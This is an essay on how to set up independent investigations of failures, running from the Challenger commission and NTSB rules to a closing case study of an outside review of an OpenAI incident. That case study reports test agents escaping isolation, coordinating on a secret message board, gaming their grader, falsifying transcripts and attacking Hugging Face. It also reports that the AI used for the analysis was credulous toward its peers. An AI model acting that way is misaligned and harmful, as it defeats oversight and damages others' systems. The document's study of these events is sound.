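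Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster* notes that the commission included Sally Ride, then an active astronaut, and Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate in physics. NASA's acting head, a former student of Feynman's, had invited him. Another member, General Donald Kutyna, had managed shuttle work for the Air Force.

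Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The rings had to spring back into shape quickly as the joints opened at ignition, or hot gas could escape. Engineers had worried about the joints for years. Two at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center urged a redesign in 1977, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, later found that the rings lost their resilience in the cold, as Physics Today reported. It was only a few degrees above freezing when Challenger launched.

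emptysqua.re's *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?* quotes a Popular Mechanics interview in which Kutyna later described how he learned this. He and Ride were walking together when she took a sheet of paper from her notebook and handed it to him without speaking or looking at him. It was a NASA document with one column for temperature and another for O-ring resilience. He said Ride was protecting the people at NASA who had given it to her, because "they could all get fired". He named her publicly only after her death in 2012.

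According to Literary Hub's *How Legendary Physicist Richard Feynman Helped Crack the Case*, NASA had been keeping the document from the commission. Kutyna had to pass on the information without exposing Ride, so he invited Feynman to dinner. He showed Feynman a carburettor he was cleaning, mentioned that its O-rings leaked in the cold, and wondered aloud whether this had anything to do with the shuttle.

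At a public hearing on 11 February, Feynman squeezed a piece of the O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in ice water. When he released it, it didn't spring back. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he told the commission that the material had no resilience for at least a few seconds at 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

The commission would probably have learned about the cold without Ride. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, had told it in a closed session the day before that his company had first advised against launching at such a low temperature. The hearing transcripts of the Rogers Commission (1986) list him and his colleagues Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson among the witnesses. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers testified that they had warned Marshall officials the night before the launch, and that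 managers at Thiokol and Marshall had rejected calls to delay it.

The people who knew the O-rings in the most detail therefore helped the inquiry as witnesses but had no say in its conclusions. Ride helped get Feynman, who had no career in spaceflight to lose, a document that NASA hadn't handed over. A confidential channel for evidence might also have got it to him. But Ride's sources knew her, and they may not have trusted a stranger with a document that could get them fired.

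The commission also distinguished between working for NASA and having taken part in the launch decision. Rogers accepted Ride as a member, but in mid-February he asked NASA to keep anyone who had taken part in that decision off its own investigating teams. Gehman made a similar request after the loss of Columbia.

### The party system

The NTSB, which investigated the McCain collision, has for decades used experts with a stake in the outcome, under rules that limit what they can influence. After a major accident, it sends a go-team of its own investigators. An investigator-in-charge divides the work among specialist groups, such as one for the engines and one for the crew's actions, and an NTSB investigator chairs each group.

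The other members of these groups come from the parties, which are organisations that had staff or products involved in the accident and have expertise the NTSB needs. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The law makes the Federal Aviation Administration a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the others.

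The NTSB needs help from manufacturers. It has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus another 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. The manufacturer's engineers can explain a part that an investigator has never seen. They also learn about a dangerous fault early enough to start fixing it on other aircraft.

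Before taking part, each party's representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which requires them to follow the staff's directions and not withhold anything relevant. They also need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation, and they can't comment publicly on the cause until the board has adopted its final report. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming compensation. It also generally excludes executives with no technical contribution, and almost never lets outside consultants join a group.

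When a group finishes its work at the scene, all its members sign the notes, and any member who still disagrees with something adds the objection to them. The chairman then writes a factual report. The parties can comment on a draft but can't veto the final version.

The NTSB's staff carry out the analysis without the parties. A manufacturer can submit its own view of the cause and recommendations, but these go into the public docket, where anyone can compare them with the final report. The board members then discuss that report in a public meeting, where the parties may not address them.

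This arrangement uses the parties' opposing interests. If a manufacturer's engineer leaves a worn part out of the notes, the airline's mechanic has good reason to object. The arrangement works less well when the parties want the same answer. After a crash that kills the pilots, for example, the manufacturer and the airline may both prefer to blame the crew, so the pilots' union is an important member of the group.

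The NTSB enforces its rules even against large companies. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about the case. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the NTSB cut off the company's access to its findings but let it remain a party to the investigation.

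The most serious criticism concerns lawsuits, since the companies that help to investigate a crash are often the ones that victims' families will sue. In RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues warned that this conflict could damage an investigation, or at least the public's trust in it. A company can benefit without lying if its engineers work hardest on the explanations that would cost it least. The NTSB's own chairman, Jim Hall, had asked for the study when several prominent crashes had stretched the agency's resources to the limit.

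The RAND researchers wanted to keep the party system and strengthen it. They recommended that the NTSB also draw on experts with no stake in the accident, such as those at universities and government laboratories. They called for better training and facilities as well, and in 2003 the NTSB opened a training academy in Virginia.

The party system has changed much less. In a description updated in March 2025, the NTSB still presents the parties as a way to stretch its small staff. Its certification addresses the risk from lawsuits by having representatives declare that they are not there to prepare for litigation, and that neither they nor their employer will later claim privilege over information they receive through the investigation. But the manufacturer still learns about the evidence months before the families' lawyers do.

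A hospital or software company that wants to copy this system needs a neutral investigator with authority over the parties. Without one, the maker's engineers are likely to do the analysis, because they will be the only people involved who understand the product.

### Deciding who may serve

A commissioner can offer an expert three roles. Members decide on the findings and sign the report. Advisers answer technical questions and check facts but have no part in the conclusions. Witnesses only give evidence. The choice between these roles can follow from two questions about each candidate:

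1. **Could an honest report criticise something the candidate did, approved or missed?** If so, she should only be a witness. This applies to anyone who built the part that failed, approved its use, was operating it at the time, or passed it in a test or an earlier review.
2. **Could the candidate or her employer gain or lose from the findings?** If so, she can be an adviser. This covers engineers from the maker's other products, competitors, shareholders and consultants who hope for a contract. She should work on specific questions under a member's supervision and sign her notes, and the commissioner should look for a second adviser with the opposite interest.

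Anyone who had no part in the events under review can be a member of the inquiry if they know enough to do the work. The inquiry may need to recruit such people from another industry or country and give them time to learn the system.

Applied strictly, this rule would have made Sally Ride an adviser to the commission rather than a member, because NASA employed her. Whoever commissions a review can reasonably make an exception for one or two insiders who had no part in the decisions under review, as long as an outsider chairs it, outsiders hold a clear majority, and the employer can't punish the insiders for what they find. Ride also had an unusually strong reason to find the right cause, because her fellow astronauts would be at risk if the commission got it wrong.

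Conflicts can appear halfway through a review, because nobody knows at the start which part failed. The commissioner should therefore ask members about conflicts again once a likely cause emerges. A member with a conflict on a minor question can recuse herself from it by staying out of the discussion and not seeing the drafts, and the report should record the recusal. If the conflict concerns the main question, she should leave the review.

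Members and advisers should disclose any part they had in the system and any public statements they have made about it. They should also list any jobs, shares, contracts or offers of work that connect them to anyone the report might criticise. The report should include these disclosures so that readers can judge whether the commissioner chose the right role for each person.

Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, and it can make advice worse. Cain ran an experiment with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

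The firm that tested the disability software could disclose its contract in full and still be unsuitable to run the review. It should instead be a witness and hand over its test plans and raw results. The new reviewers may need one of its engineers to show them how to rerun the tests, but they should decide for themselves whether the tests were good enough.

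## Setting the questions, access to evidence and right to publish

Reviewers with no stake in a failure can still write a misleading report if their terms of reference contain the wrong question or leave the evidence with the organisation under review. The commissioner usually writes these terms within days of the failure, before anyone knows the cause. She should settle them before announcing the review, because afterwards the organisation has the credit for holding it and less reason to compromise.

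She can borrow much of the wording from rules already in force. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) sets the standards for air accident investigations in countries that have joined the Chicago Convention, though a country can notify ICAO that it departs from a standard. US statutes give the NTSB its powers, and the Inquiries Act 2005 lets British ministers set up public inquiries that can compel evidence. A company or hospital has no such powers, so it must get similar results by contract.

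The sample wording in the tables below is for an imaginary ambulance service. On 3 March it switches to new dispatch software, which loses 212 emergency calls over two days.

### The questions and who can change them

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | "Why did the software lose calls?" | "Why did callers get no ambulance, who knew of the risk, and why did the service go live?" | The reviewers mention something important and call it out of scope |
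| Period | "3 and 4 March" | "From the decision to replace the old software until response times return to normal" | The first event in the timeline is the first lost call |
| Changes | "The chief executive may amend these terms" | "The reviewers may widen the questions. Nobody may narrow them without the reviewers' consent" | A question in the first version is missing from the last |

A narrow question can produce a report that is true but misleading. Suppose a service's new call-handling software deleted a call whenever the same person rang back within a minute. If the reviewers were asked only why calls were lost, they would describe this fault correctly, and readers would blame a programmer. Readers wouldn't learn that a tester had reported the fault in January, or that managers had kept the launch date because the licence for the old software was running out. The supplier would fix the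 fault, and the service would launch its next system in the same way.

When the government set up the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system in 2020, under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, its terms excluded the Post Office's prosecutions. The inquiry could have explained the software's faults accurately without asking how the company had used Horizon's figures to convict people. The sub-postmasters' main campaign group refused to take part. In 2021 ministers gave the inquiry powers under the Inquiries Act 2005 and widened its terms, and it went on to question the lawyers and investigators behind the prosecutions.

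But reviewers may never finish answering a very wide question. In June 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced an inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, covering the eight years from 2001. He said he had been advised it would take a year. The chairman, Sir John Chilcot, published the report of about 2.6 million words in July 2016.

A commissioner can avoid both problems by setting a few questions that the reviewers must answer, letting them follow the evidence beyond those questions, and having them report in stages. The Horizon inquiry published its first volume, on compensation and the effects on the victims, in July 2025 without waiting for the rest. A review can cover a long period even if it has few questions to answer. The HealthCare.gov case study covered events from more than three years before the website opened, so it could trace the confusion over who was in charge.

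Under Annex 13, the investigating authority decides how far to investigate, based on the safety lessons it expects to learn. The Inquiries Act gives more control to the minister, who sets the terms and can amend them after consulting the chair. The minister can also refuse to pay for work outside the terms, and can end the inquiry early if they give Parliament the reasons. This control is a weakness if the minister's own department bought the technology that failed.

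Air accident investigations have a similar weakness, because the country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, even if its own forces may have shot the aircraft down. ICAO adopted an amendment in March 2026 after some countries stopped investigations or handed them to other organisations, which led to late reports or none at all. The new guidance, which takes effect in November 2028, suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite observers, but it doesn't require these measures.

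The terms should also state the review's purpose. Like an Annex 13 investigation, a British inquiry can't rule on civil or criminal liability, but under the Act it must not withhold a finding just because readers might infer liability from it. The British rule is probably the better model for a company's review, since a reviewer who avoids every sentence that might embarrass someone will have trouble explaining a decision.

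### Getting the evidence

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | "Staff should keep relevant records" | "The service and its supplier stop all deletion today and copy every log to the reviewers within 48 hours" | Someone rebuilds a server before the reviewers have copied it |
| Interviews | "Managers will arrange and attend interviews" | "The reviewers choose the witnesses. No manager attends, and each witness may bring one companion" | Several witnesses use the same unusual phrase |
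| Access | "Reasonable access to relevant information" | "Direct access to the software, test results, named mailboxes and supplier's records. An outsider settles disputes within three days" | The reviewers get summaries and demonstrations |
| Time and staff | "The reviewers will report in 30 days" | "First facts in 30 days and a full report in nine months, with money for two software specialists" | The questions grow but the deadline and budget don't |

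The clause on preserving evidence is the most urgent, because repairs destroy evidence. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes must photograph or otherwise record any evidence that might disappear. Rescuers can still move the wreckage to free people or remove a danger. The ambulance service can follow the same principle by copying the faulty software and its logs before fixing the software, unless copying them would make patients wait.

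Annex 13 requires "unrestricted access to all available evidential material without delay". Some governments have still read this as permission to restrict access, and the 2026 amendment clarifies the wording to stop them. A vaguer phrase in a company's contract, such as "reasonable access", will cause far more trouble.

The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. The chair of a British inquiry under the 2005 Act can demand documents, written statements or attendance at a hearing. Anyone who ignores the chair's demand without reasonable excuse, or deliberately hides or destroys relevant documents, commits an offence and can be imprisoned.

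A British inquiry can't use these powers to demand material that a witness could withhold from a civil court, including privileged legal advice. The Horizon inquiry saw the Post Office's legal advice because the company agreed to waive privilege. The inquiry had trouble getting other documents on time. In July 2023 it postponed the evidence of a key witness, a former Fujitsu engineer, because the Post Office had only just disclosed thousands more documents. Sir Wyn then said he would use his formal powers for future requests.

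A private reviewer can't threaten anyone with prison for withholding evidence, as Second Sight found when the Post Office kept back its prosecution files. The commissioner needs another way to enforce requests, such as withholding the supplier's next payment until it hands over its logs. She can do this only if the purchase contract allows it, so the ambulance service should have secured access to the logs when it bought the software.

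A dispatcher is unlikely to say that her manager ignored a warning if the manager is in the room. The NTSB lets each witness choose one person to accompany them, which prevents an employer from sending its lawyer to every interview uninvited. But representatives of the parties often take part in the NTSB's interviews, so an employer may still hear what its staff say. The ambulance service would do better to keep its managers and its supplier out of the room and let them send questions in advance.

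### What witnesses can safely say

ICAO's standards protect certain records, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical information and the investigators' analysis. A country can release these for purposes other than the investigation, such as a prosecution, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The final report can include parts of these records that are relevant to the analysis, but investigators may not publish the names of those involved.

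The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over matters the report mentions. Courts can apply this strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the Board's report, which contains its view of the cause, from the investigator's factual report, which the bar does not cover. A victim's family can therefore use the facts but has to prove the cause again with its own experts. This burdens the family, but it also gives companies less reason to dispute the Board's conclusions.

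A contract can't create the same protection. Even if the ambulance service promises its dispatchers that nobody outside the review will see their statements, a court may later order the service to hand the statements over. Before each interview, the reviewers should tell witnesses who will see their statements and which promises a court might override. Some witnesses will say less as a result, but a broken promise would make staff less willing to talk to the next review.

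### Comments, secrets and publication

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | "The reviewers will not receive confidential material" | "The reviewers see confidential material and agree to protect it" | The supplier calls its basic design a trade secret |
| Comments on drafts | "The service will approve the draft" | "Anyone the draft criticises has 30 days to comment. The reviewers decide what to change" | A finding becomes milder without any new evidence |
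| Redaction | "The service may remove sensitive material" | "An outsider approves each cut, and the report marks its place and gives the reason" | The cuts cluster around one manager or decision |
| Dissent | "The panel will report unanimously" | "Any member may publish a separate opinion in the report" | A member resigns shortly before publication |
| Publication | "The service will publish in due course" | "The reviewers publish on 1 December, whether or not the service is ready to respond" | The service briefs journalists while the report stays secret |
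| Follow-up | "The service will consider the recommendations" | "A named director answers each recommendation in 90 days, and the reviewers return after a year" | The progress report lists meetings and new policies |

Comments on a draft can correct errors, but they also give powerful people a chance to soften it. Under Annex 13, investigators send the draft to the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the operator's country, and any others that took part in the investigation. These countries have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators must then amend the report to include the substance of a comment or, if the country prefers, append the comment. Only technical disagreements can go in the appendix. A manufacturer can therefore have its objection published with the report, but it can't delete the finding.

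British inquiries send warning letters to people they may criticise. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a report can't contain explicit or significant criticism of someone who hasn't received such a letter and had a reasonable chance to respond. Lawyers call this practice Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over criticism by government inspectors. It is fair to the people criticised but can be very slow. Setting a short deadline and sending people only the passages about them can save time. The reviewers should also check disputed passages with the junior staff who gave the original evidence. Otherwise, a supplier's lawyers may send 40 pages of objections to a dispatcher's account, and she may never hear about them.

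Under the Inquiries Act, an inquiry may see evidence that is withheld from the public. A minister can issue a restriction notice, and the chair a restriction order, to limit attendance at hearings or the disclosure of evidence. Possible grounds include national security and commercially sensitive information, but the minister or chair has to weigh the harm against the public interest. The chair can't lift a notice that the minister has issued.

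The minister normally publishes the final report, unless the chair has taken on that task. Anything the minister withholds has to meet a legal test, and the report must reasonably reflect any disagreement within the panel. A private commissioner who copies these arrangements should give the minister's role to someone outside the organisation. Redaction rights have become a particular problem in the contracts AI companies offer outside investigators.

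A fixed publication date is valuable even if the reviewers sometimes miss it. ICAO requires the final report to be published as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can be. If the report takes longer, the investigating country must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues. For accidents that attract heavy public attention, ICAO also recommends a written preliminary report of the established facts within 30 days.

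Reviewers need to publish urgent findings before their final report. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the Board issued urgent recommendations in March, after finding that the airspace design posed an intolerable risk. The transportation secretary acted on them immediately, months before the Board finished its investigation in early 2026.

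### Who checks what happens next

The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations because, by its own account in FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*, it has "no enforcement or regulatory powers". But federal transport agencies must respond to them. PHMSA, which regulates pipelines and hazardous cargo, acknowledges this legal duty in *Aviation Recommendations*. Annex 13 gives a country that receives a recommendation 90 days to report what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing. The country must then monitor its own progress.

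A division of the NTSB's staff evaluates the replies and proposes a status for each recommendation, and the Board's members approve the status. Under the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response" and becomes "Open—Acceptable Response" if the recipient plans to do what the Board asked. If the recipient disagrees or takes too long, the Board can mark the response unacceptable and keep the recommendation open while it tries to persuade the recipient.

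The Board closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient reports that it has completed the action or a suitable alternative. It uses "Closed—Unacceptable Action" when further argument seems pointless, and "Reconsidered" when the recipient convinces it that the advice was wrong or unnecessary. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a similar system and treats silence for 270 days as an unacceptable response.

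The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That is impressive for an agency that cannot give orders, but the figure reveals little about recent years. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008. Figures this steady are probably running totals, which would hardly move even if agencies rejected most of one year's recommendations.

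In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and only 12 as unacceptable, but these figures exclude disputes it was still trying to win. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard remained open with unacceptable responses, including 62 to the road safety regulator and 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). During the year the Board had closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable.

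Journalists who looked at individual regulators found worse records than the overall rate suggests. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the Board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or superseded. That figure overstates refusals, because the Board also supersedes a recommendation when it writes a better one. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes another analysis, which found that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

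Recommendations can also stall when they need new laws. In July 2026, six months after the NTSB made 50 recommendations about the Washington collision, its chair said the country was no nearer to closing many of the serious safety gaps. She said Congress had taken significant steps but had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

These figures all count what recipients did, but a recipient can carry out a recommendation in full without making anyone safer. Whether a closure is judged acceptable also depends largely on the recipient's own account of the work. The ambulance service's reviewers can check more directly because they have only one system to examine. A year later, they could spend a day ringing the dispatch centre twice within a minute from the same phone, and ask to see the test results for the next software launch. If new evidence contradicts their original findings,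 they should reopen the review, as Annex 13 requires after an air accident.

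## The outside review of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

By 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had agreed terms with three outside reviewers. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and worked under contract to METR. Four weeks later the three published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also described the terms of their work in unusual detail, so it is possible to examine how the review was commissioned.

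In early July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and switched off some of its usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and many began looking for ways to fool the program that would mark their work. Some reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack that got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and made this public on 21 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

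### What OpenAI asked the reviewers to find out

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

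The first six questions resemble ones in a post METR had just published on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, but also convenient for OpenAI, since the answer could put some of the blame on the outside researchers who designed the test. METR answered that the test did contribute, because agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. But the test's design doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents.

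The review left out three further topics that METR's earlier post had proposed: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. Its terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

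OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. It told the reviewers that a model had first gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The reviewers found support for the end date but had no mandate to check the start date. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the scope as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the reviewers examined but differs from the terms of the review.

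These dates leave out relevant events before and after them. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and on 19 July they broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

The reviewers could read the agents' records only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled the data.

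The reviewers had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the reviewers could only study what the model had done. They couldn't rerun it under different conditions to find out why.

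### How the findings changed over three visits

OpenAI invited the reviewers for two days. They worked there for six, over three visits, and each time they learned enough to rewrite much of their report. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and a growing set of transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run, in this case including its written reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the reviewers could conclude |
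|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | What kinds of messages the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How the agents had organised large joint projects, and that some had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

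After the first visit, METR sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to be sure it had seen everything relevant. METR also offered to proceed without that data, as long as the report disclosed the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to assemble the full records.

To measure the gap in their transcripts, the reviewers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the reviewers had transcripts for roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

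OpenAI invited the reviewers back rather than publishing at that point with a note about missing data. It gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simple search for agents that used the message board, so its staff no longer had to judge which transcripts were relevant. METR took a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93, and probably the right agent for another six. It estimated that it now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

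Many other reviews would benefit from this test, in which a reviewer takes a random sample from one set of records and checks whether the files the organisation handed over account for it. METR's version had two weaknesses. OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and it made that copy on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had made any important changes but couldn't rule it out.

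On their third visit, the reviewers learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. It usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The reviewers also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained falsified results. The agents had meant to deceive the automated marker, and all the examples METR found were small tests. But the transcripts were the reviewers' main evidence, so they needed to know that agents could falsify them.

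Cotra said the team's understanding had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would probably have mentioned neither the chief coordinator nor the falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the review twice, but the review's terms didn't require it to, and METR had no way to insist.

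### What OpenAI could take out

The agreement let METR give a general description of the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Almost everything the reviewers saw was private, so OpenAI could have deleted most of their findings.

OpenAI used the right much more sparingly than that. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word and paraphrase some others. It also removed information about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

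Marking the redactions helps, but some of them still prevent readers from checking the work. For instance, METR calculated that 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity had disappeared from the transcripts when their computer environments were reset. METR thought this figure was too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent, but OpenAI redacted the reasons. METR also warns that it may have rounded the numbers in a chart of the same resets in a way it is deliberately not describing.

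OpenAI also sent comments or edits on four occasions between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The report doesn't list these changes, so readers can't tell whether METR softened any criticism. After removing anything confidential, OpenAI and METR could have published the comments, as the NTSB does with manufacturers' submissions.

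In a footnote to its report, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that the reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR nevertheless stands by its substantive conclusions.

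Few reviewers would admit this, and METR's candour is a good reason to take the rest of its report seriously. The admission also supports Brundage and colleagues' concern about assessors who depend on being invited back. METR was public-spirited in wanting other companies to remain willing to cooperate, but this would have influenced the report in the same direction as wanting to protect its own access.

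METR may also have underestimated the effect, as the participants did in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. This is a reason to rely more on METR's counts and quoted records than on general assessments such as its praise for OpenAI's openness.

Redaction is still a problem. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, kept the right to require some redactions when it gave six METR employees access to its internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

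### An AI model that analysed its own attack

The three reviewers had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, more than they could read themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, so a single transcript could be longer than a shelf of novels. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

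The agents used in the review ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Copies of Sol made up about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. In a human inquiry, this would plainly count as prior involvement.

METR found several errors in Sol's work, some of them only after a long time:

- An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
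- An early search for deception missed the falsified results. A later search designed to find them still missed the ones made by the agent that had founded the message board.
- A search for agents that had thought of alerting a human returned ten examples, of which METR considered only three to six genuine.

Sol's mistakes also tended to favour the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second Sol agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was, above all, "very credulous".

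METR found no specific evidence that Sol had lied to protect the other agents, but couldn't rule it out. If Sol was careless and tended to believe whatever it read, that would explain all the errors METR describes. An AI model with no part in the attack might then have made most of the same mistakes, and METR says it has seen similar unreliability in earlier work. But Sol's output alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

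The risk affects some findings more than others. The reviewers counted the messages with fairly simple text searches, although AI agents wrote most of those searches. The figure of 700 attackers came from Sol's classifications. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends even more on Sol's judgement, because a credulous reader is likely to miss such deception. METR acknowledges that its searches may have missed stronger examples.

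OpenAI, the company under review, supplied the records, the office and Sol, the AI model the reviewers used to read the records. METR had few alternatives to using AI in the time available, and says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without it. The reviewers checked selected passages themselves. OpenAI also had to give them a version of Sol without its usual cyber filters, which had been blocking the analysis, and raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

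A later review could reduce the problem by having another company's model analyse the same random sample of transcripts and people read a small part of it without seeing either model's conclusions. OpenAI might hesitate to show its agents' reasoning to a competitor's model, but it could run an openly available one on its own computers. Where the two models disagreed, the reviewers would know that a person needed to check the conclusions.

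### The reviewers' ties to AI companies

METR took no fee from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. The reviewers used the credits for the investigation, and credits are much less of a temptation than cash that METR could spend on salaries. METR's continuing need for access is a bigger concern, because it can't test a company's unreleased models unless the company gives it access.

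METR also has ties to the industry it assesses. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside if it were held to accountants' independence standards.

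Most of the public criticism came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR permanent access to AI companies. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a writer's claim that some of METR's funding can be traced to a donor with a large stake in Anthropic, but Protos had not verified it.

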